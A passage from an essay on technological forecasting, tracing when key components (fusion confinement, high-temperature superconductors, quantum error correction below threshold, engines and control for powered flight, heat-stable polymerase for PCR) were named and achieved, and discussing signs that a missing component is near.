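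*n*²⟨*σv*⟩*ε*/4 ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*, or *nτ* ≥ 12*T*/(⟨*σv*⟩*ε*).

Multiplying both sides by *T* gives the triple product, *nTτ*. Between about 10 and 20 keV, ⟨*σv*⟩ grows roughly as *T*², so the required triple product stays near 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. Radiation and impurities raise it somewhat.

Wurzel and Hsu collected about six decades of published results in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) and updated them to mid-2025 in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). Some of their figures for magnetic machines appear below. The performance gap compares each figure with 3 × 10²¹.

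| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (Britain) | 9 × 10¹⁴ | about 3 million |
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 150,000 |
| 1976 | PLT (United States) | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 900 |
| 1984 | Alcator C (United States) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 25 |
| 1995 | TFTR (United States) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | about 4 |
| 2021 | JET (Britain) | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | about 14 |

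The record rose nearly a millionfold in 38 years, doubling about every two years, and no machine of the same type has beaten it since. All of these machines except ZETA are tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. The 1995 figure also makes TFTR look closer to ignition than it was. Its plasma was at 43 keV, where ⟨*σv*⟩ no longer rises as fast as *T*² and ignition takes a triple product of about 8 × 10²¹, so the true gap was closer to a factor of 10. Wurzel and Hsu warn that density and confinement time can be traded against each other but not against temperature.

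Much of the slowdown came from the cost and slow pace of building. Larger plasmas hold heat longer, so the obvious next step was a much larger machine, and governments chose to build ITER, an international tokamak. It has been delayed repeatedly, and Wurzel and Hsu now project its result for 2039. JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, used longer pulses to prepare for ITER instead of aiming for a record gain. The best pulses released 59 and then 69 megajoules (MJ), the most energy that any magnetic machine had released in one pulse. Their scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel, was 0.33 and 0.37, compared with 0.63 in 1997.

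The first fusion machine to release more energy than it delivered to its target was a laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. It fires about 2 MJ of light at a target containing a small capsule of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. Its gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered, was about 0.01 in 2013 and still only 0.09 in February 2021. In August 2021 a shot reached 0.69 because the centre of the fuel ignited and the burn began to spread. The gain passed 1 in December 2022, at 1.5, and reached 4.13 in April 2025, when 2.1 MJ of light released 8.6 MJ. The laser's energy had hardly changed since 2013. Near ignition, the fuel begins to heat itself, so a small improvement in the target or the pulse produces a large jump in output.

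Even a gain of 4 is far below what a laser fusion power station would need. Lawson's criterion for a useful reactor was a gain of 2, but he assumed that the plant could turn a third of all its heat into electricity and feed it back into the plasma. NIF's laser draws about 300 MJ from the grid to deliver 2 MJ, so at the same one-third conversion it would need a gain of more than 400 just to power itself. A laser that was 10 per cent efficient would still need a gain of 30. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires at most a few times a day. Wurzel and Hsu call the Lawson criterion "only one of many equally important factors" in judging whether a design can become a commercial plant. Others include making tritium inside the plant and building walls that survive years of neutron bombardment.

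Private companies now hope to overtake ITER by using stronger magnets, which confine a plasma in a smaller machine. SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is projected to reach a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹ in 2027. Its magnets depend on a material that physicists had not expected to exist.

### Superconductors above the temperature of liquid nitrogen

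A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a critical temperature. Until 1986 every known one had to be cooled to within about 23 degrees of absolute zero (23 K), which in practice required liquid helium, a scarce and expensive coolant. Liquid nitrogen costs far less and boils at 77 K, so superconductivity above that temperature was an obvious threshold. In 1964 William Little of Stanford University proposed a type of organic molecule that he calculated would superconduct above room temperature, but nobody has made it work.

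Steady searching among metals and alloys raised the record temperature for superconductivity from 4 K in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, where it stalled. Theory suggested there was little left to find. In 1968 William McMillan used the accepted theory of superconductivity to estimate that the best family of compounds then known could reach about 40 K. Many physicists treated roughly that figure as a general limit, although the estimate applied only to superconductors that work by the accepted mechanism.

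Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, looked instead at oxides, ceramics that are mostly poor conductors. In 1986 they reported signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Early in 1987 groups under Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu in the United States replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K. The record rose from well below the threshold to well above it in about a year. Physicists still have no agreed theory of why these oxides superconduct.

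The higher temperature met only one of the requirements for the cheap power lines and levitating trains that newspapers expected. The new materials were brittle, so manufacturers could not simply draw them into wire. They also consisted of many small crystals, and researchers soon found that a misalignment of a few degrees between neighbouring crystals cuts the current sharply. A wire therefore needed its crystals lined up over hundreds of metres. Manufacturers first packed powder of a related oxide into silver tubes and rolled them flat, which worked but used a lot of silver. In the 2000s they learned to grow a thin oxide film on a metal tape with a carefully aligned surface. SPARC's magnets use this kind of tape, and the developers tested a large magnet at 20 tesla in 2021. Most hospital scanners still use a niobium alloy and liquid helium, because that wire is cheap and reliable.

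### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems such as tiny superconducting circuits, which lose their state easily. A good operation on two qubits now fails about once in a thousand tries, but many useful calculations need fewer than one error in 10 billion. Researchers don't expect to build parts that reliable, so they use error correction, which spreads the information of one dependable "logical" qubit over many unreliable ones.

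The extra qubits also make errors. According to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010), physicists invented quantum error correction in 1995 and proved the threshold theorem in 1996. Under the theorem, a computer can run for any length of time with as few errors as desired if every component's error rate is below a fixed value. Above that value, adding qubits increases errors, which is why *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes the threshold as a minimum standard that experiments must meet before error correction is worth doing.

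The theorem guaranteed that a threshold existed, but its value depended on the code, the method of spreading the information across qubits. For chips on which each qubit can interact only with its neighbours, early schemes required error rates of one in 100,000 or lower. By 2010 the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, had raised the threshold to about 0.75 per cent. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) used simulations to estimate it at between 0.5 and 1.14 per cent, depending on the assumptions about noise. Theorists had thus reduced the performance gap by a factor of several hundred without changing the hardware.

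The hardware for quantum error correction took longer to develop than expected. According to *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), observers expected Google's 72-qubit Bristlecone chip, announced in 2018, to run the surface code. Four years later the demonstrations were still small, and the largest that the review describes used 17 qubits. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, August 2024) reported the first clear success, comparing codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a 105-qubit chip. A code of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 qubits, and a larger distance lets it withstand more errors. Each increase of two in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The distance-7 logical qubit made an error in 0.143 per cent of its correction cycles and lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the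 chip.

The factor of 2.14 is roughly the threshold divided by the chip's overall error rate, so the margin was thin. If errors kept falling by this factor with each step up in distance, getting from 0.143 per cent to one error in 10 billion would take distance 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Halving the physical error rate would reduce that to about 1,500. Large computations need many logical qubits, and Google's experiment stored information but did not compute with it.

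Once the chip was below threshold, the team could look for rarer faults. In an earlier processor, bursts of errors about every ten seconds, probably from high-energy particles, had limited any code to about one error in a million cycles. Redesigned circuits removed that limit. Using a simpler code, the team then found a new limit near one error in 10 billion cycles, from bursts that hit about 30 neighbouring qubits roughly once an hour. The team did not know what caused these bursts, and could hardly have found them earlier, when ordinary errors hid them.

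*Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026) puts the threshold at about 1 per cent and the noise of current processors at about 0.1 per cent, and describes its simulated codes as comfortably below threshold. A tenfold margin should cut the logical error rate about tenfold with each step in code distance, but Google's hardware achieved only about a twofold reduction. The 0.1 per cent figure is typical of the best two-qubit operations, whereas a full correction cycle also includes measurements, idle waiting, stray interactions and qubits that leak into states they should not occupy.

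### Why the waits differed

People who named a missing component could direct the search for it when physicists already knew it was possible. Kao had scattering measurements, Whittle knew that a compressor's efficiency could in principle approach 100 per cent, and the quantum engineers had a theorem. Szilard and the superconductor researchers had nothing comparable, and their components came from unexpected sources. But knowing that a component was possible did little to determine when it would arrive. The hydrogen bomb had proved by 1952 that fusion fuel can ignite, and magnetic fusion has still not achieved ignition.

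Funding and the time each attempt takes explain more of the timing. Whittle waited six years for backing, then had a running engine ten months after ordering it. Fusion has had far more money, but each large tokamak takes a decade or more to plan and build, so researchers get few attempts.

Most of these components also turned out not to be the last ones needed. The "Met" column in the table gives the year a component first passed its threshold, and a usable technology usually took years longer.

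| Component and threshold | Named | Met | Wait | Physical limit, as understood when named | Effort | What was missing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre that loses under 20 dB/km | 1966 | 1970 | 4 years | Known, and low enough | Several large laboratories | Strong fibre, lasting lasers |
| An element that gives off more than one neutron per neutron absorbed | 1933 | 1938–39 | 5–6 years | Unknown | Very little on the chain reaction itself | Graphite without boron |
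| Compressor and turbine efficient enough to drive a jet | 1930 | 1937 | 7 years | Known, and far off | Almost none until 1936 | Steady combustion, a better compressor |
| Superconductor above 77 K | 1964 | 1987 | 23 years | Widely put near 40 K, wrongly | Steady, but mostly on metals | Flexible wire with aligned crystals |
| Qubits with errors below the code's threshold | 1996 | 2024 | 28 years | No known barrier | Small at first, large since the 2010s | Far more qubits, and a cure for error bursts |
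| Fusion plasma that heats itself | 1955 | Laser: 2021. Magnetic: not yet | 66 years; over 70 so far | Ignition known to be possible, confinement uncertain | Large, but few big machines since the 1990s | Efficient lasers, rapid firing, tritium supply, durable walls |

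## Which missing components were recognised only afterwards?

Lawson in 1955 and Kao in 1966 knew what they were waiting for, but other people who wanted a technology did not. Some named a component that was no longer the obstacle, some needed one that already existed in a field they didn't follow, and others needed an effect that nobody had yet observed. A list of late inventions on The Roots of Progress makes part of this distinction. The telegraph had to wait for the theory of electromagnetism and followed soon after it, but the historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to the flying shuttle before Kay invented it in 1733, so weavers had apparently lacked only the idea.

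### The wrong component: powered flight

In the 1880s Thomas Edison tried to find out how light an engine a flying machine would need. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane* (1990), he had a kind of helicopter in mind, so he turned rotors with an electric motor and measured their lift on a platform scale. He concluded that the engine could weigh no more than 3 or 4 pounds per horsepower. He then built an engine that ran on ticker tape treated with nitrates to make guncotton, an explosive. A whole roll exploded at once and burned an assistant, and Edison returned to inventions that were more certain to sell.

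Edison's figure applied only to a helicopter. In the conclusion of *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), Octave Chanute, a railway engineer who collected the records of earlier attempts to fly, worked out what other designs would need. From trials with models, he estimated that one horsepower could hold up about 100 pounds of fixed-wing aeroplane in level flight. The structure and one man would take half of that, leaving 50 pounds per horsepower for the engine and its supplies. The same calculation left 25 pounds for a machine with flapping wings and 15 for one lifted by screws.

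The lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, slightly too much for an aeroplane. The lightest gas engines weighed 88 and electric motors 130. But the steam figure came from ships, whose builders had less reason to save weight. Like the handbook figure that put Bell Labs off glass fibre, it reflected what users had needed so far. Once people who wanted to fly set out to build lighter engines, Lawrence Hargrave made a steam engine of 10.7 pounds per horsepower, and Hiram Maxim made one of 8. By 1894 the best engine weighed a sixth of what Chanute's aeroplane allowed per horsepower. Chanute warned that climbing would take extra power and that only experiment could confirm his proportions, but a sixfold margin left a good deal of room for error.

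In the same year Maxim tested a steam-driven machine weighing three and a half tons. It ran along half a mile of railway track, with guard rails to keep it from rising far. It lifted a few inches and broke a guard rail, and Maxim shut off the power. He decided that a practical machine would have to wait for a better internal-combustion engine.

Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, drew the opposite lesson from what was evidently the same trial. He divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, and considered the first two already solved "to a certain extent". In his account, Maxim's machine could lift itself but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Once somebody solved that problem, he said, "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

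A glider balances when its centre of gravity coincides with its centre of pressure, the point where the air's push effectively acts. The centre of pressure moves whenever the angle between wing and wind changes, which happens constantly in gusty air. Otto Lilienthal, the German gliding pioneer, swung his body to move his centre of gravity to match. He made about 2,000 glides before a fall killed him in August 1896. Wilbur Wright estimated that these gave him only about five hours in the air over five years, in stretches of about ten seconds, and thought this was too little practice even for cycling through a crowded street. He and his brother Orville planned to practise for hours at a time by holding a glider on a rope in a steady wind. In 1900 they managed only about two minutes of free gliding, but they found that twisting the wings kept the machine level better than shifting the pilot's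 body.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a respectable reason for working on the engine instead. In 1896 two of his steam-driven models, each about 16 feet long, had flown 3,300 and 4,200 feet on an even keel. He took their shape to be stable, so a larger copy that could carry a man seemed to need mainly more power. In *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (1911), Langley and his engineer Charles Manly, who wrote the part on the full-sized machine, call a light and powerful engine the greatest difficulty that the years of work on models had revealed. The design allowed 640 pounds in all, including a 200-pound, 24-horsepower engine. That is about 8 pounds per horsepower, a requirement six times as strict as Chanute's.

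In December 1898 Langley ordered a 12-horsepower engine weighing no more than 100 pounds from Stephen Balzer, a New York engine builder, for delivery by the end of February. In June 1900 Manly could still neither accept nor reject it. The whole engine spun around its shaft. This cooled the cylinders but threw the oil outwards, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* puts the output at 6 to 8 horsepower. Manly fixed the cylinders in place, cooled them with water and immediately got 12 to 16 horsepower. By March 1903, after further rebuilding, the engine gave 52 horsepower and weighed about 120 pounds, or 207 pounds with its cooling water, flywheels and other fittings. The heavier figure works out at 4 pounds per horsepower, which would have met even Edison's standard. Google Arts & Culture credits the engine with the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906.

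Langley's machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. Manly blamed the launching gear, which he said had damaged the machine both times before its ability to fly could be tested. Smithsonian Magazine blames Langley for enlarging his models without allowing for the greater forces on a full-sized machine. On either account, the crashes do not show that poor control defeated him.

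The earlier records are better evidence. Langley had planned to test the balance first, with a single underpowered engine and a dummy in place of the pilot, but he dropped the plan when the engine was late. The model flights had also shown signs of trouble. On 22 June 1899 one model reared up twice in a moderate wind and nearly came down on the houseboat. The team stopped flying that day when the wind passed 12 miles an hour, about half the speed of the wind in which the Wrights' glider carried a man the following year. The next day a gust tipped the same model nose-first towards the water. Manly traced some of the trouble to a workman who had secretly stiffened a spring in the tail.

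On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash, the Wrights flew with a 12-horsepower engine that their mechanic, Charles Taylor, had helped them build in about six weeks. The engine weighed about 180 pounds, no lighter for its power than the gas engines Chanute had described when he introduced Wilbur's lecture two years earlier.

| Year | Engine or requirement | Pounds per horsepower |
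|---|---|---|
| 1880s | Edison's requirement for a helicopter | 3 to 4 |
| 1890 | Lightest steam engine in use | 60 |
| 1894 | Chanute's requirement for an aeroplane | 50 |
| 1894 | Maxim's steam engine | 8 |
| 1898 | Langley's order to Balzer | 8.3 |
| 1901 | Gas engines, as Chanute described them | 12.5 to 15 |
| 1903 | Manly's engine, with water and flywheels | 4 |
| 1903 | The Wrights' engine | about 15 |

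Powered flight needed both a light engine and a means of control. Anyone who named the engine as the missing component in 1885 was right, because the engines then in use could not have kept a machine in the air, however skilled the pilot. By 1900 light engines existed, but a means of control was still missing. Some accounts still give the engine most of the credit. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a 2026 post by the economist Alex Tabarrok about Brian Potter's survey of inventions, puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, because engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880. Chanute's figures suggest a slightly later date, but the reasoning is sound. A historian can use it to date when flight became possible, but a forecaster in 1900 needed to know what was still missing.

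Wright was too confident that the existing components were good enough, though. According to Lilienthal's tables, the 1900 glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a 21-mile-an-hour wind, but it needed nearly 20 degrees in a 25-mile-an-hour wind. Late in 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel to measure wing shapes, and then they had to work out their own theory of propellers because they could find no usable one.

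### Parts that already existed: PCR and the maser

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Heating the DNA to about 95 °C separates its two strands. As it cools, short pieces of synthetic DNA called primers attach at either end of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme called a polymerase builds a new strand from each primer. Every round can double the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion. Kary Mullis thought of the method in 1983 at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. Heat destroyed the polymerase he and his colleagues first used, which came from a gut bacterium, so they had to add more after every heating.

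The Cetus team needed a polymerase that could survive repeated heating, and other scientists had already purified one. In 1969 Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze described *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium from the hot springs of Yellowstone that grows best at about 70 °C. Because it must copy its DNA at that temperature, its discovery showed that a heat-tolerant polymerase existed. Alice Chien, David Edgar and John Trela of the University of Cincinnati purified the enzyme in 1976. At 95 °C it takes about 40 minutes to lose half its activity, so about 60 per cent remains after 30 rounds with a minute at that temperature in each. It also works at temperatures where primers stick only to closely matching DNA, so the reaction copies fewer unintended sequences. The Cetus team made its own supply and published the results in 1988.

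The need for a heat-stable polymerase was recorded before the enzyme was described. In 1971 Kjell Kleppe, Har Gobind Khorana and their colleagues described a procedure very close to PCR and noted that each cycle would need a fresh dose of enzyme. They treated this as a nuisance in a procedure that few people used, and nobody looked for a polymerase that could withstand the heat. The Cincinnati group that described such a polymerase had little reason to look for a use in copying DNA. To make the connection in 1980, an observer would have had to know both papers and think that large-scale copying was worth doing.

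The maser, a microwave amplifier and the forerunner of the laser, had even older parts. Albert Einstein showed in 1917 that a wave of the right frequency can make a molecule in a high-energy state give up its energy and strengthen the wave, a process called stimulated emission. In an ordinary gas, low-energy molecules outnumber high-energy ones, sometimes only slightly, so the gas absorbs more than it emits. In ammonia at room temperature, the upper state of the strongest microwave line holds about 99.6 per cent as many molecules as the lower one.

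The Columbia University physicist Charles Townes wanted shorter waves than electronic tubes could produce. In 1951 he worked out how to make high-energy molecules outnumber low-energy ones. He would send a beam of ammonia through an electric field that pushed the low-energy molecules aside, and pass the rest into a resonant cavity, a metal box in which reflected waves build up. If the molecules supplied energy faster than the walls absorbed it, the waves would sustain themselves. His group had the device running by 1954.

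Physicists had used molecular beams since the 1920s, had measured ammonia's microwave absorption in 1934 and had resonant cavities by the end of the 1930s. Townes later argued that somebody could have combined these into a maser much earlier. But most people who knew about stimulated emission did not work with cavities and feedback, and most who did were engineers who did not think about the states of molecules. Wartime radar brought the two groups together. Joseph Weber in Maryland and Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow reached similar schemes within a few years of Townes, which suggests that more than an idea had been missing. The war had also left physicists with microwave equipment and the skill to use it, which few had in 1935.

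### An effect nobody had seen: the Fleming valve

Unlike the inventions of Townes and Mullis, the vacuum tube depended on a new phenomenon. In 1880 Edison put an extra electrode into a bulb while investigating why his lamps blackened on the inside. A current crossed the empty space from the hot filament when the electrode was positive, but not when it was negative. He patented the arrangement as a way of monitoring voltage and did not pursue it further. The effect became easier to understand after J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. A hot filament gives off electrons, which are negatively charged, so only a positive electrode attracts them.

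John Ambrose Fleming, who had advised Edison's lighting company in London, studied the effect for several years. From 1899 he also advised Guglielmo Marconi's wireless company, which needed a better way to detect radio signals. A radio signal reverses direction hundreds of thousands of times a second, so its average is zero, and a meter too slow to follow it shows nothing. A device that lets current through in only one direction leaves a steady flow that a meter can register. In 1904 Fleming tried using one of the old lamps as this device, and it worked. Two years later Lee de Forest added a third electrode, which led to the amplifier that radio, long-distance telephony and eventually ENIAC required.

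In 1878 an engineer could have described the need to strengthen a faint telephone signal, but had no reason to look for a solution inside a light bulb. Nobody could have identified the missing component by studying the problem, however carefully. At most, a good observer could have noticed that every known method fell far short.

After 1880 the obstacle was different. The effect was in print and people could buy the lamps, but nobody used one to detect radio for 24 years. For much of that time there were no radio signals to detect, but Fleming knew about both the lamps and Marconi's problem for about five years before he connected them. He also had little need for the electron theory, since he could see that the current flowed only one way.

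### Whom should an observer have believed?

In most of these cases someone had said the right thing in time, but people with equal or better credentials disagreed. The Wrights, for example, were bicycle makers with far less scientific standing than Langley, who ran the leading scientific institution in Washington. By Townes's account, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the two most eminent physicists in his department, told him about two years into the maser project that it would not work and that he should stop wasting money. He also recalled that Niels Bohr and John von Neumann doubted it on theoretical grounds. A molecule crosses the cavity in about a five-thousandth of a second, and by the uncertainty principle so short a crossing should blur its frequency by several thousand cycles per second. Townes expected a much purer signal because the wave already in the cavity drives the molecules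 in step and lasts longer than any one molecule's crossing. Radio engineers relied on the same behaviour in ordinary oscillators, so the critics could have checked his argument before the machine ran.

A correct prediction is also less impressive than it sounds, because with enough authors writing enough lists, one of them will have put the right item first. Chanute's 1894 chapter lists ten problems, including materials, starting and landing. Langley had named control as clearly as anyone when he wrote in 1891 that leaving the ground and returning safely depended on an unexplored art that he was not yet prepared to enter. He and the Wrights differed over what to work on first. Neural network researchers later had a similar argument over whether they lacked better methods or only faster computers.

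For flight, the evidence available by the end of 1896 could have identified control as the missing component. Chanute's comparison of engine weights showed that power was no longer the obstacle. Maxim's machine had risen under its own power, but rails kept it level, so his trial did not require balance. Gliders tested balance without an engine. In June 1896 Chanute took three younger men to the sand dunes on Lake Michigan, where they made about 100 glides in a machine of Lilienthal's type, which he found "cranky and uncertain". He wrote that he learned more about the practical requirements of flight in those two weeks than in years of study and experiments with models, and he concluded that fitting a motor before solving balance would be premature. Lilienthal died six weeks later. Wright allowed that weak structures might have caused the deaths of Lilienthal and the English glider pilot Percy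 Pilcher, but the trials with Lilienthal's type of machine still suggested that control was the problem.

Chanute had identified the missing component by its function but chosen the wrong means, so an observer who trusted him would still have backed the wrong machines. He wanted automatic stability, with wings mounted on springs so that they gave way to gusts and returned to position by themselves, while the Wrights left the correcting to the pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Chanute glider with paper tubes for spars collapsed after rain in 1901, and two more failed in ten days of trials the next year.

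The most useful trials used a crude substitute for one missing component and tested the rest. Lilienthal and Chanute tested gliders, with gravity in place of a motor. Chemists at Cetus had no heat-stable enzyme, so they added fresh polymerase after each heating. This was slow and fairly expensive, but the DNA still multiplied, which showed them that the method worked and that a heat-stable enzyme would make it practical. Langley could have done something similar by putting a man in an unpowered copy of his machine, which would have cost much less than five years of work on an engine. Fusion engineers have no cheap substitute for a burning plasma, so they cannot yet test a reactor's walls and tritium supply together under real conditions.

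## What signs show that a missing component is near?

The Cetus chemists could tell from their slow version of PCR that a heat-stable enzyme would make the method practical, but not when one would be available. Five signs can suggest that a missing component is near: a measured performance gap, an improving trend, room below the physical limit, an existence proof, and several independent routes.

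### A measured performance gap

The gap between a component's current performance and the performance the technology needs shows roughly how much work remains. A component that must improve 3 times is usually closer than one that must improve 3,000 times, so an observer can rank the obstacles by this ratio. People who say that a technology needs a "better" component but cannot give the ratio have often not settled on a design.

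Either number in the ratio can be wrong. A new design can change the threshold even if the component stays the same, as the surface code did for qubits. The best measured level may reflect only how hard people have tried, as the handbook figure for silica did.

The choice of scale matters too. Whittle hoped to raise compressor efficiency from 65 to 80 per cent, a gain of less than a quarter that would cut losses by more than two-fifths. For forecasting, the useful scale is the one on which past progress has been steady, because otherwise there is no steady rate to extrapolate.

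### An improving trend

If a component's performance grows by a constant factor each year, its natural logarithm rises by a constant amount *g*, the yearly log growth rate, and

time to threshold = ln(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ *g*.

A component with a performance gap of 50 that improves at a rate of 0.35 a year would double its performance about every two years, the pace that Gordon Moore of Intel predicted for the number of transistors on a chip. It would close the gap in about 11 years (ln 50 ÷ 0.35 = 3.91 ÷ 0.35).

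An error in the gap changes the estimated wait much less than an error in the rate, because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap. If the threshold turns out to be twice as demanding, the wait grows by only two years. But at a rate of 0.10 a year, roughly the rate at which solar panels have become cheaper since 1980, closing the same gap takes 39 years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliable such extrapolations are. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, from transistors to Japanese beer. They then made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each time measuring the rate of improvement over the previous five years, extending it by up to 20 years and comparing the result with the actual cost.

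Their errors grew with the forecast horizon for two reasons. Each year brings a random shock, such as a shortage or a lucky improvement, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. The forecaster has also measured the rate from a limited record, and any error in it grows with every year of the forecast. In their model, the logarithm of the cost *τ* years ahead has a standard deviation of

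*σ* = *K* × √{[−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] ÷ (1 + *θ*²)}.

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to measure the rate. *θ* is how far one year's shock carries over into the next, and a value of 0.63 matched the observed errors. In the formula, the *τ* term accounts for the accumulating shocks and the *τ*²/*m* term for the error in the rate.

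Technologies that improved faster were noisier. On average, the noise *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, which gives 0.29 for the component in the example. Laser diodes, which improved at 0.36 a year, also had a *K* of 0.29.

With 20 years of past data and a horizon of 11.2 years, *σ* is 1.6, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.6, or about 5. The forecast was a 50-fold improvement, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 10-fold and 250-fold. The component has a 5 per cent chance of being past its threshold after 6 years, a 50 per cent chance after 11 and a 95 per cent chance after 25. With only ten years of data, the factor would be more than 6 instead of about 5.

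Those dates depend on the component continuing to improve in the same noisy way. The table adds two other cases, with illustrative probabilities. In one, the trend has a 25 per cent chance of stopping for good before it reaches the threshold. In the other, the trend continues, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody finds a different material or method that immediately passes the threshold.

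| Years from now | Trend continues | Trend may stop for good | Trend continues, or a jump comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 10 | 39% | 29% | 64% |
| 15 | 75% | 56% | 88% |
| 20 | 90% | 67% | 96% |
| 25 | 95% | 71% | 99% |

If the trend might stop, the chance of success never rises above 75 per cent. If a jump is possible, it accounts for nearly all the chance of success in the first five years. Someone who expects a component much sooner than its trend implies is therefore counting on a jump, and the trend is little help in estimating how likely a jump is. The record temperature for superconductors did not rise from 1973 to 1986, so the formula would have given an infinite wait just before the record jumped past 77 K.

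Farmer and Lafond provide good evidence on ordinary trend breaks, because several of the technologies they studied had such breaks and the measured forecast errors include their effect. They found little sign of unusually large shocks and no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Their data are less reassuring for a missing component. They measured the costs of products already on sale, which change each year through many small improvements. But a component that nobody has yet made well enough has no market price and may depend on a single advance. They also excluded 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of a record cannot know whether the technology will end up in that group.

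Some forecasters predict costs from cumulative production instead of calendar time, on the theory, known as Wright's law, that costs fall as makers gain experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size. So agreement between them on a date is only slightly stronger evidence than one forecast alone.

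### Room below the physical limit

The room below the physical limit is the ratio of the limit to the threshold. If this ratio is less than 1, nobody can build the component and the design has to change, as with the village committee's half-watt amplifier. If it is only slightly more than 1, the component may be possible, but the trend will probably slow before it reaches the threshold.

A common way to allow for this is to assume that growth slows in proportion to the room left, which produces an S-shaped curve. If the performance gap is *G* and the limit is *L* times the current level, the time to threshold becomes

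ln[*G*(*L* − 1) ÷ (*L* − *G*)] ÷ *g*.

For the 50-fold gap at 0.35 a year, the wait is still about 11 years if the limit is 20 times the threshold, but it rises to 13 years if the limit is twice the threshold and 16 years if it is only 20 per cent above it. So an observer does not need to know the limit precisely if it is clearly several times the threshold. The curve is an assumption, though, and real components can stall well below what physics allows.

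This sign can mislead in both directions. There can be plenty of room for improvement before anyone knows how to use it, as the failed gas turbines of the early 1900s showed. An apparent lack of room may come from a narrow theory, as McMillan's 40 K limit for superconductors did. Before accepting a limit, an observer should check whether it follows from something general, such as the conservation of energy, or from a calculation about the one kind of device that people have studied.

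### An existence proof

An existence proof can show that a component is possible even when nobody has a theory of how it works. It also avoids some of the errors that a calculation can contain, because people can observe whether the real thing works. But it may differ from what the technology needs in scale, surroundings or cost.

The Roots of Progress discusses a small sphere, described by Hero of Alexandria, that spun as steam escaped from it. The sphere showed that steam could turn something, but not that it could drive a pump. According to an analysis cited there, James Watt's engine produced about a quarter of a million times more torque, or turning force. Thomas Newcomen's practical engine used a piston instead. The sphere is therefore weak evidence that the Romans could have had steam power, as some people conclude.

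A design on paper is even weaker evidence that a missing component is near. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 for an idea similar to the transistor, which Bell Labs sought to patent in 1948. Brian Potter writes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that Lilienfeld probably never built his device and almost certainly could not have, because suitable materials did not exist.

An existence proof shows that something is possible, but it is most useful when little work remains to turn it into the required component. *Thermus aquaticus* contained the enzyme that the PCR chemists needed, so they only had to extract and produce it. Kao's block of silica was clear enough, but somebody still had to make it into a fibre with a core. The hydrogen bomb used a suitable fuel for fusion power but showed almost nothing about how to confine that fuel in a power station.

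### Several independent routes

Several independent routes to a component give some protection against the failure of any one. If each of *n* routes has a probability *p* of success by a given date, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

Success is more likely than not when five independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working, because the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

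Now suppose that all five routes depend on one unproven assumption, which is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that each route succeeds 40 per cent of the time if it is true. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance, so assessing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67 per cent to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46 per cent. With ten independent routes the chance would be 89 per cent, while with ten that share the assumption it could not exceed 50 per cent.

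Whether routes are independent or share an assumption also affects what people should conclude from failures. If four independent routes fail, the fifth still has a 20 per cent chance of success. If the routes share an assumption, four failures reduce the probability that the assumption is true from 50 to about 11 per cent, and the fifth route's chance of success drops below 5 per cent.

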